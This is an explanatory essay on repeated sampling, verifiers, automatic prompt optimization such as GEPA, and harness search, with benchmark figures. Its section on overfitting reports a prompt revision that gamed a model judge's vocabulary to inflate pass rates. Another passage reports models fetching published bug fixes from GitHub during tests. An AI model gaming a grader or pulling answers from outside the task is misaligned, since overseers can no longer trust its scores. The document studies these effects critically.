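A reliable automatic check makes it easy to find a right answer among the samples. The proof language Lean, for example, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A user can sample until a proof passes, so the success rate equals coverage.

Where no such check exists, the usual fallback is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Voting works if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and two wrong ones come up 30% each, the vote is almost always right with enough samples. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and a wrong one 40%, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. Once the most common answer is clear on every problem, more samples no longer improve accuracy.

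Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition-style mathematics. Going from 100 samples per problem to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Their methods for selecting an answer included voting and a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Some of the correct answers they missed were probably lucky guesses that a sound check would have rejected, but the 57-point gap leaves plenty of room for better selection.

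The model's own probabilities help a little in choosing among samples. Chen and colleagues gave a second version of Codex extra training on correct functions, and it solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. Drawing 100 samples per problem and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%. Choosing with the unit tests instead, which are small programs that check the code on known cases, raised it to 77.5%.

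### Checks that let wrong answers through

Unit tests only try some inputs, so a program with a bug can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this limits the accuracy repeated sampling can reach. If a model writes correct code 1% of the time, code with a hidden bug that passes the tests 1% of the time, and failing code otherwise, then sampling until something passes will give correct code half the time. A budget of a million samples makes it more certain that something passes, but the code that passes is still correct only half the time.

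To measure how much resampling can help, Stroebl and colleagues let models resample until their code passed HumanEval's original tests, then checked that code against a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models produced more code that passed the first set and failed the second. For some of them, even unlimited sampling could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

More attempts can also make results worse. Easy tasks get a passing answer within a few tries, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong answer that passes was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computation was free. If wrong answers are harmful enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

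Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so the result supports writing better tests as much as it counts against sampling. Sampling does not have this ceiling when a proof checker verifies the answers.

Checks can also reject correct answers. In the competitive programming set that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used, 35 of 122 problems had tests that failed some solutions listed as correct. Rejecting a correct answer mainly wastes samples. Tests that give different results on the same code are a bigger problem, because more attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass by luck. Such tests affected 11.3% of the software bugs, but leaving those bugs out changed the overall results little.

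### How much the choice itself adds

Choosing one of 64 samples takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits of selection. Doubling the number of samples adds one bit, so choosing one of 10,000 takes only about 13.3 bits.

Six bits of choice change the distribution of answers by somewhat less than six bits. The standard measure of the change is the KL divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages this over the new distribution. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Give every answer a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence is

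∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) × ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, units of 1.44 bits. For n = 64 it is 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits. It would be 6 bits if the best of 64 draws always ranked in the top 1/64 of the model's answers, but it often ranks a little lower.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, and a loose one when the model often repeats the same answers. If a model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time, best-of-64 nearly always returns the good one. This roughly doubles the good answer's probability, a change of about one bit, and a larger n cannot raise the change above one bit. Turning a 2% success rate into certainty takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. Further samples add nothing once the verifier has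 found a correct answer.

### A person as the verifier

Selection is far more powerful when it happens during the writing. Someone who chooses among four candidates for each of twenty successive paragraphs makes 40 bits of choices after reading only 80 paragraphs. To make 40 bits of choices by selecting one finished text, they would need about a trillion texts to choose from.

The pseudonymous researcher janus built a tool called Loom for this way of working, and spent hundreds of hours exploring GPT-3. Loom displays a text as a branching tree. The user can generate several continuations at any point, follow the promising ones and abandon the rest. The user judges the continuations by taste, because there is no automatic check for whether a story is interesting.

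One product was an imitation chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan novel. In it, a professor describes magical books that hold many possible stories at once, and the characters seem to come close to realizing that a machine is writing them. Alexander calls it a "rigged demo" because janus spent a long time generating stories and chose a favorite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts.

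Some readers of Alexander's post objected that they could not tell how impressed to be, because the apparent insight might come from people searching until something looked insightful. To address this, janus often publishes a count of the bits of selection, with 2 bits for each choice among four paragraphs. One reader replied that a count taken from the finished text misses the branches the user explored and dropped. If a writer reaches a good passage after 4 bits of choices, then tries 100 alternatives and keeps the original, the count is still 4 bits because it leaves out the comparison with those alternatives.

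The path count is a fair measure of how easily the model would produce the passage again, given the same few choices. Judging whether the passage is remarkable requires counting the dropped branches too, just as a tester who reports the best of fifty prompts should mention the other forty-nine.

Human edits are harder to count. According to a note with *language ex machina*, an essay by the OpenAI model code-davinci-002, the text was curated on Loom, and the person who posted it made occasional small edits. One could measure an edit by how improbable it was under the model. A typed word with a probability of one in a thousand would then count as about 10 bits, as much as five choices among four paragraphs.

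Specifying the wording of twenty paragraphs would take thousands of bits, so the model, not the forty bits of selection, must account for the sentences. But forty bits is plenty to determine what a story is about, and a reader who sees only the finished chapter can't tell whether GPT-3's characters grew suspicious on one branch in four or one in a million.

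## Automatic search for better prompts

A good prompt can be reused on new questions, whereas a person steering a story on Loom has to start choosing again with the next story. A long search for a good prompt can therefore be worthwhile. Researchers have automated that search, and most of their methods repeat the same loop. A program runs a prompt on example tasks and scores the answers. A language model then writes a revised prompt, which the program keeps if it scores better. The weights of the model that does the tasks don't change. Finding the best possible prompt is computationally hard in general, so these methods return the best one they find within a set amount of computation.

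### From scores to written feedback

The methods differ mainly in what they show the model that writes the prompts. APE, the method in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, gives the model solved examples, has it propose instructions that could have produced them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. OPRO, as Zhou and Cheng (2026) describe it in *What Should the Reflector See?*, shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Scores alone give little information about what to change. In a test in *MAGE* (2026), OPRO returned its starting prompt unchanged on every run.

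MIPROv2, the main competing method in *GEPA*'s experiments, searches over worked examples as well as instructions. It collects examples by running the program and saving successful attempts. With 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples, even a program with a single prompt has 324 combinations. MIPROv2 tests some of them, fits a statistical model of which instructions and example sets are associated with high scores, and uses that model to choose what to test next.

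GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) has the rewriting model read the failures themselves. It draws these failures from a learning set of examples and compares prompts on a scoring set. Each round goes as follows.

1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at the start holds only the original prompt.
2. Run it on a minibatch of three examples from the learning set. Record the model's reasoning and outputs, the score, and any text that the grading produced, such as a compiler error or a list of requirements the answer missed.
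3. Show a language model the prompt, the records and the feedback, and have it work out what went wrong and write a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples, and discard it unless it scores higher than the old one.
5. Score a surviving prompt on the whole scoring set and add it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the scoring set. If a program uses several prompts, GEPA rewrites them in turn.

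The "Pareto" part is the rule for picking a prompt to revise. Suppose the scoring set has four examples. Prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. A search that always revises the highest-scoring prompt would keep revising A. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every example, but it keeps C, because only C solves example 4 and it may contain an idea that A lacks. GEPA then picks A three quarters of the time and C one quarter, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best.

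On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, this rule gained an average of 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top prompt and 5.1 for keeping the four best. Later work makes the rule look less essential. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) repeatedly revised a single prompt, without a pool, and matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts. Their advantage grew with the strength of the rewriting model, so the pool may matter most when that model is weak. GEPA also doesn't always beat MIPROv2. Of nine tasks in *PrefPO* (2026), MIPROv2 did best on three, GEPA on two, and the paper's own method on the other four.

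### What an evolved prompt contains

One program in the GEPA experiments answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. The prompt for its second search query began as one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

The version that GEPA evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini is about a page long. It tells the model that the first search already used the question, so the new query should look for documents the first one missed. It advises the model to look for a larger or related subject that the summary only hints at, rather than paraphrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of one parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region, such as the Madeira archipelago.

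Other evolved prompts are mostly about format. Giummarra and colleagues traced DeepSeek V4 Flash's gain in mathematics largely to readable answers. The prompt behind that gain told the model to output only the boxed result and specified conventions such as exact values instead of decimals. Average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. The automatic search gained 5.6 points, while a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand gained 2.0, which is within the range of chance.

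### GEPA against GRPO

The comparison that made GEPA well known used Qwen3-8B on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several Wikipedia articles. PUPA tests whether a program can get help from an outside model without leaking a user's personal details, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The other two are sets of math problems.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
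|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, averaging about 3,900, or roughly a sixth as many. The often quoted figure of 35 times fewer compares GRPO's 24,000 rollouts with only the 678 that GEPA took to reach its best IFBench prompt.

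Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from the two Wikipedia tasks, where it scored 19.0 and 13.7 points higher. On the other four tasks, its lead averages less than one point. GRPO's win on AIME is also weak evidence, since the 6-point difference is nine answers out of 150.

### Why written feedback can teach more per attempt

When an attempt fails, GRPO uses only the fact that it scored lower than other attempts at the same problem. If all 12 attempts in a group get the same score, they provide no training signal. The model can learn to search for the region instead of the parish only after it writes such a query by chance, and training then makes similar queries a little more likely.

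After a single failure, GEPA's rewriting model can read that the article on the region was missing and turn this into a general rule for every later question. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, while the name of one missing article out of a million carries about 20 bits.

The written rule helps only if the frozen model can carry it out. Qwen3-8B can evidently search for a wider region when told to. Perhaps no comparable instruction would make it much better at competition mathematics, which would fit GEPA's smaller gain on AIME.

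### Was the comparison fair to training?

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats search efficiency, feedback quality and the behavior a search can reach as separate possible explanations for results like these. The GEPA experiment changed all three at once. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the tasks where GEPA was far ahead, its feedback text listed the relevant documents that the program still had to find, while GRPO received a number.

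But MIPROv2 doesn't use that text, and it still beat GRPO by 12.0 points on HotpotQA and 8.7 on HoVer. So the richer feedback can account for the gap between MIPROv2 and GEPA, but hardly for all of GEPA's lead over GRPO. The rest of that lead suggests that the GRPO training runs were weak, since 24,000 rollouts moved the HotpotQA score by only one point.

The training settings give some reasons to suspect this. The main runs used LoRA with matrices of width 16 and 150 or fewer training examples for most tasks. The program also accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the training run, the weights changed only 25 times. The researchers tried several learning rates and other settings by hand. They also repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning on a simplified version of HoVer, and GEPA's lead was similar, so LoRA probably doesn't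 explain the gap. But that comparison doesn't rule out the other settings, and it covers only one task, again one where the feedback named the missing documents.

The comparison was a strict test of GEPA in one respect, because Qwen3-8B generated the prompts itself and no stronger model could add knowledge to them.

Prompt search seems to get more out of a few thousand rollouts than training does when the feedback is informative. Training might overtake it with more rollouts, since 24,000 is a modest budget for reinforcement learning and some projects use hundreds of thousands. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) later alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning and compared the combination with training alone.

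### What the rewriting model should read

Zhou and Cheng used a search similar to GEPA and varied only the evidence shown to the model for each prompt revision. On five datasets, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights both did the tasks and rewrote the prompts. Showing it only failures produced the largest average gain, 8.0 points. Most of that came from one set of mathematics problems, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Mixing failures and successes in nearly equal numbers gained 7.5 points.

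Part of the benefit seems to come from testing prompts rather than from reading examples. When the model rewrote the prompt without seeing any examples, the average gain was 1.4 points if the search skipped the quick test on three examples and 4.5 points if it included the test. A version that read a random sample of attempts and used the same test gained 3.6 points. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per dataset, so a difference of a point or so means little, but the benefit of reading failures is less general than the HotpotQA result suggests.

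### Which problems to search on

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, looked for the reason that prompt search works on some tasks and fails on others. A search has to recognize good prompts by their measured scores. Take N prompts with true success rates p₁ to p_N on one problem, and sample M responses with each. The expected variance of the measured scores is

[(N − 1) / N²] × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

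where p̄ is the average success rate. The part with M in it is sampling noise, and more responses reduce it. The rest is the real difference between prompts, which is all that a search can use.

On AIME problems, the noise in scores was larger than the real differences between prompts. Adding problems reduces the noise, but it also shrinks those differences, because a prompt that helps on one problem may hurt on another. Gao and colleagues therefore searched on only the two AIME 2024 problems, out of 30, on which candidate prompts' scores differed most. Their search trains a model to write prompts and keeps the model that answers the problems frozen.

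The resulting prompt raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025. Searching on all 30 problems left the model at 47.2%, and GEPA left it at 46.9%. The successful prompt asked for an unedited stream of thought, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt contained a fact about line segments of fixed length that seems to come from a training problem.

The 7-point gain is the best of several attempts. Another pair of problems gave 50.1%, and with a smaller model the best pair added little more than a point. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help on most questions, using all 64 training examples gave 39.5%, while using only four gave 35.7%, barely above the starting score of 35.0%.

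A search can also make new examples. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, used each failure to generate more problems that target the same weakness. With the same optimization budget, the extra problems improved the results of other prompt optimizers by 2 to 9 points and those of GRPO by 4 to 8 points. So when prompt optimization or GRPO stops improving, the cause may be a shortage of useful examples.

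### Training a model to write prompts

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, October 2026) trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model whose weights were left unchanged. The Qwen model reads gpt-oss-20b's answers to ten questions, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for all later questions. Its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. During training, the Qwen model made 12,800 attempts at writing a prompt, which required on the order of 128,000 answers from gpt-oss-20b. That is far more than a GEPA search needs, but the trained model can then write a new prompt from only ten marked answers.

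On the Enigmata puzzles, gpt-oss-20b scored 51.6% with the trained writer's prompts, 44.8% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts from Claude Opus 5. The trained writer also beat GEPA on these puzzles and on a set of hard reasoning problems, although GEPA used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts. On block-stacking plans, the trained writer's prompts scored 46.6%, behind GEPA's at 50.8% and Claude Opus 5's at 58.1%. On JustLogic, a logic test not used in training, GEPA reached 65.5% and the best trained writer 54.4%. GEPA could search on JustLogic itself, while the writer was given only ten attempts at a time.

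These gains may overstate how much ability the prompts uncovered. The task model ran at low reasoning effort, and Singhal and colleagues deliberately picked benchmarks on which more effort helps a lot. One of the trained writer's prompts forbids guessing and orders the model to trace every step. Raising the effort setting might have produced much of the same improvement.

### Overfitting and gaming the score

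Like any method that picks the highest of many scores, these searches overstate the winning prompt's score, especially when they use few examples to choose it. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised an agent's reward from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks it used for selection. On 500 tasks about other topics, the prompt it selected raised the reward from 0.702 to 0.781.

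A prompt's gain on the questions used to select it sometimes disappears on the test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, eight of Zhou and Cheng's nine strategies replaced the starting prompt. Each new prompt scored between 4 and 7 points higher than the starting prompt on the selection questions, but lower on the test. The losses can also be large. In one comparison in *MAGE*, GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0%, while the starting prompt scored 62.4% and a plain request to reason step by step scored 68.0%.

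A bad starting prompt is another risk. GEPA builds each prompt on an earlier one, so a mistake in the original can survive many revisions. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. A method that sometimes restarts from a different point reached 87.6%.

Testing a prompt on new questions from the same source doesn't reveal every problem. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer as they collect narrow rules. These prompts can do well on such questions but fail on harder or slightly different ones. By default, GEPA instructs the rewriting model to include all the niche facts about the task that it can find, which encourages this kind of growth. Longer prompts aren't always worse, but *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that edits that added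 complexity tended to go with lower scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning.

The loop improves whatever score it receives, which is also why GEPA produced the prompt about honey and the Nile when its goal was reversed. Wahi describes a production system in which a language model judged explanations of defects. One revision of the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. A person can notice such a trick by reading the prompt, but noticing it in a change to the weights is much harder.

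### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt optimized for one model sometimes works well on another. The prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0. Searching directly on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it to 65.2, so the transferred prompts gave about three quarters of the gain from direct search. Half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where advice about second searches would probably help most models.

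Other results on transferring prompts between models are mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers helped on chess puzzles, 16 hurt and 2 made no difference. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that transferred prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, and left about 90% of the answers unchanged.

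Prompts seem to transfer better between related models. The prompt that Gao and colleagues found using two AIME problems also helped a 30-billion-weight model from the same family. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used search to find prompts that made a small Qwen model's writing more varied and original, and these prompts also improved two much larger Qwen models. Prompts found on Llama and Mistral models gave the small Qwen model only about two thirds of the gain in variety that its own prompts did.

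A likely reason is that an optimized prompt mixes advice about the task, which any capable model can use, with corrections for one model's habits. The trained writer in *RLPE* could adapt its prompts to each new model, because it read that model's attempts before writing. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model it had trained with, by 12.3 points. They raised GPT-5 nano's score by only 1.2 points, and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 1.7 points and that of Google's Gemma 4 by 3.4 points.

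## Search over the program around the model

A prompt can only change what a frozen model reads. The harness around the model can also run tools, store notes, split a task into several requests and reject bad answers. Because the harness is ordinary code, it can do part of the task itself. A search over harnesses therefore has more ways to raise a score than a search over prompts, but less of that score may be due to the model.

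### What a harness controls

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a large program. It can't see the files until the harness gives it a tool for reading them. Some harnesses offer only a command line, while others add separate tools for searching and editing. Each request to the model includes the history of the run so far. This history may outgrow the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. The harness can then stop the run, drop old material or have the model summarize it.

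The harness can also split the job into separate requests, such as one to find the faulty file and another to write the fix. It can check the fix with tests or another request, and start again if the check fails. A stopping rule ends the run when the model signals that the task is finished, or when the run reaches its limit on steps or time.

Small decisions of this kind can cause a model to fail tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular coding harnesses. Some responses from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, hit the length limit. The Claude Code harness prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode doesn't. On a set of 447 software bugs, 34 OpenCode runs ended in a cut-off response, and 33 of those runs failed.

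Context handling matters most when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 software bugs, with a context window of 20,480 tokens. Better context handling raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, and the same settings helped three other models. With a large window, the two configurations performed similarly on two of three benchmarks.

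### A coding agent that rewrites the harness

People have mostly designed harnesses by hand, reading failed runs and changing the code. Meta-Harness gives this job to a coding agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In each round, the agent looks through a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier harness. It works out what went wrong and writes one or more new harnesses. A program then tests these on a set of search tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

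The prompt searches described earlier give the rewriting model a few records or a summary. A single Meta-Harness evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, and the agent chooses what to read. Lee and colleagues tested whether access to the full logs matters, using tasks such as predicting a disease from its symptoms or a criminal charge from the facts of a case. When the agent saw only code and scores, its median harness got 34.6% on the search tasks. The median was 34.9% when the agent also saw written summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it saw the full logs instead of the summaries.

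On held-out test questions, the selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. It lists every possible label, shows the most relevant past example of each, and then sets similar examples with different labels side by side. Most of the gain came from the legal cases. On nine datasets not used in the search, the selected harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the hand-designed harness and 67.0% for a prompt without examples.

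For mathematics, the agent wrote a harness that looks up similar problems in a library of more than 500,000 solved ones and puts them in the prompt. On 200 olympiad-level problems, this raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. But a standard keyword search of the same library reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the library, and the search over harnesses added 1.3 points.

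The third test used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The agent's first six changes all lowered the score. The agent found that the first two both included a new instruction to clean up, which had led the model to delete files it still needed. On the seventh attempt, it left the existing logic alone and added a short report at the start of each run, listing the files, programming languages and package managers available. This saves the model a few steps of exploring the environment.

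With Opus 4.6 doing the tasks, the resulting harness passed 76.4% of them, while the best hand-built harness the search started from passed 74.7%. The difference is one and a half tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares harnesses on coding problems, also used Meta-Harness to improve a harness and found gains with all three models it tried. It warns against treating these gains as a fair comparison, because the search and the final score again used the same tasks.

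### Strong models write a program for a weak one

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where strong models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed frozen. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each strong model, which the study calls a builder, received 195 questions with answers, 5% of the total. It could write any program, test it on those questions, study the mistakes and revise.

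The table compares GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under a plain prompt with its average accuracy in six harnesses written by GPT-5.5. The last column gives the share of questions that ordinary code answered without the model, averaged over 18 harnesses that recorded it, which came from several builders.

| Benchmark | Subject | Plain prompt | GPT-5.5's harnesses | Answered by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
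| BigToM | Whether a character noticed a change | 50.3% | 100.0% | 94% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs, sometimes with deception | 56.9% | 80.3% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | Goals and beliefs behind a series of actions | 41.2% | 84.2% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM | Goals and beliefs of people dealing with each other | 46.9% | 85.7% | 36% |
| Average | | 48.8% | 87.5% | |

The best harness, also by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. Qian and colleagues' headline result, a rise from 49% to 91%, is therefore the best of 57 runs. The runs averaged 76.3%, and every one beat the plain prompt. The final test seems to have included the 195 questions that the builders had seen. The harnesses scored only about 2 points higher on those questions on average, so including them can have added at most about a tenth of a point.

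Harnesses scored higher when the builder did more reasoning. Those written by Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1% when it worked at its lowest reasoning effort and 85.6% at its highest. The number of times a builder tested its harness was almost unrelated to the final score.

All 57 harnesses forced answers into a readable format, and nearly all detected which benchmark a question came from and handled each benchmark separately. Forty-five had special handling for wording such as "least likely" in place of "most likely". Only seven had an extra checking pass, and they scored 10 points lower on average than the rest, though differences between the builders may explain that.

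The move into code works because many of the stories follow a pattern. Suppose Anna puts an apple in a box and leaves, and Ben then moves it to a drawer. To answer where Anna thinks the apple is, a program can record who was present at each event and return the last place where Anna saw it. To answer where Ben thinks Anna believes it is, the program can use only the events that Ben knows Anna saw. Small models often lose track of such details, but a program cannot once it has read the story correctly. Across the 18 harnesses, accuracy tended to be higher when a larger share of answers came from code (a correlation of 0.72).

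The plain prompt also made the starting point look worse than it should. MMToM-QA questions have two options, so 41.2% is below guessing. Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger model, scored 98% on MuMA-ToM with the plain prompt but only 49% on BigToM, where guessing gives 50%. Since it could handle the social reasoning in MuMA-ToM, its low BigToM score was probably due to how BigToM asks its questions or scores the answers. A useful comparison would be a prompt with clear instructions about format and reasoning but no benchmark-specific rules.

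### Whose ability does the score measure?

One harness written by Opus 4.7 answered every question in code and got 87.9% right. Two written by GPT-5.5 left at most 2% of the questions to GPT-5.4-mini and scored above 90%. These scores measure almost nothing about what GPT-5.4-mini can do. The best harness answered 86% of the questions in code, so its 91.2% score mostly reflects the understanding of the four benchmarks that GPT-5.5 wrote into the program.

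Qian and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because finding the patterns is part of the builder's task, and they suggest using the setup to test builders. That seems right, but the score should then be credited to the builder. Some harnesses left much more of the work to GPT-5.4-mini. One that Sonnet 4.6 wrote answered only 46% of the questions in code and still scored 87.0%, so the small model could evidently do a good deal of the reasoning with suitable help.

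In the extreme case, the harness contains the answers, which can happen by accident if it has internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

A simple control is to keep the harness and replace the model with a much weaker one, or with random guesses. In the notation used earlier, with w₀ for the replacement, the tester reports

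J(w, h) − J(w₀, h)

For a harness that contains an answer key, this difference is zero. Qian and colleagues' data include a partial test of this kind, with a harness people designed for theory-of-mind questions. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% and Gemini-3.5-flash scored 76.1%. In the harness, they scored 93.9% and 94.1%. Either the harness handled most of the steps at which Gemini-3.5-flash had been better, or both models were close to the highest score the test allows. Testing a much weaker model in the same harness would help to tell which.

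The difference can also overstate how much the models differ in reasoning. A harness may rely on details of one model's output, such as how it formats a tool call, and a replacement may fail only because its output differs. Testers should read some of the failed runs before attributing the whole difference to reasoning.

Another control is to have the tested model write its own harness, so that no stronger model can add knowledge. Harnesses written by GPT-5.4-mini raised its own average from 48.8% to 68.1%, half the gain it got from harnesses written by GPT-5.5. The small model could still learn from the 195 worked answers, but the case for calling this 19-point gain elicitation is much stronger.

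Testers can also try the harness on kinds of task its builder never saw. New questions from the same benchmark are not enough, because they often share its templates, and a program that parses Hi-ToM's stories may fail on the same story in different words. Lee and colleagues' nine extra datasets are a better test. For theory of mind, a fifth benchmark would show how much of the improvement carries over.

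Finally, a report should record what task knowledge the harness contains: its rules, the libraries or websites it can reach, who wrote it, and how many answers it gives without the model. Code length is a poor substitute, since it was only weakly related to accuracy in Qian and colleagues' runs. The number of bits needed to select a harness doesn't measure this knowledge either. Choosing one of 60 harnesses takes about 6 bits, but each may contain hundreds of lines that a strong model wrote before the selection.

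### A large gain without any task knowledge

The gap on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, is nearly as large as some of these but has a different cause. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model got this score with the "provider adapter", the harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

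In the standard harness, a model that has worked out what a lever does must write that in its notes or work it out again. Keeping the model's reasoning makes both unnecessary. With the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the standard harness on games that both solved.

The adapter contains no information about any of the games, so the extra 30 points must come from the model's own conclusions, which the standard harness discards. The lower score is still useful because it measures how well the model does when it must choose what to write down.

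The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score. With a similar harness, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored far lower. The harness preserves the model's reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning is good.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness with a sandbox, where the model could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find paths, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. Here too, code did some of the model's work, but the tested model wrote the code itself, during the test and without any worked answers. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of model and tools because its human players had no such help.

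### Comparing finished coding harnesses

Once a harness provides the basics a model needs, switching to another often changes the score very little. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, pass rate | MiniMax M2.5, pass rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
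| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 and 1,547,000 |

Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, or four tasks, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The token figures may be unreliable, because Goose's own count probably leaves out text that it resends on every turn. That count works out at roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, whereas the leanest harness in Liu and Han's study sends about 800 tokens with each request before adding any history. Vats and Golev say that differences in accounting may contribute, but they consider the ratio robust.

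Costs in other studies vary much less. Liu and Han priced every run's tokens at the developer's list prices and found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared a neutral harness with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models, on 80 coding tasks from a private collection. The neutral harness cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task. For each model, the two harnesses' pass rates differed by no more than 1.3 points, though a test with so few tasks could have missed a real difference of several points.

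Liu and Han also measured how much results vary between identical runs. On the 45 hardest bugs in their set, rerunning the same model in the same harness flipped a median of 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Switching harnesses also flipped 13%, and switching models flipped 26%. On the larger set of bugs, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line, was 0.2 points.

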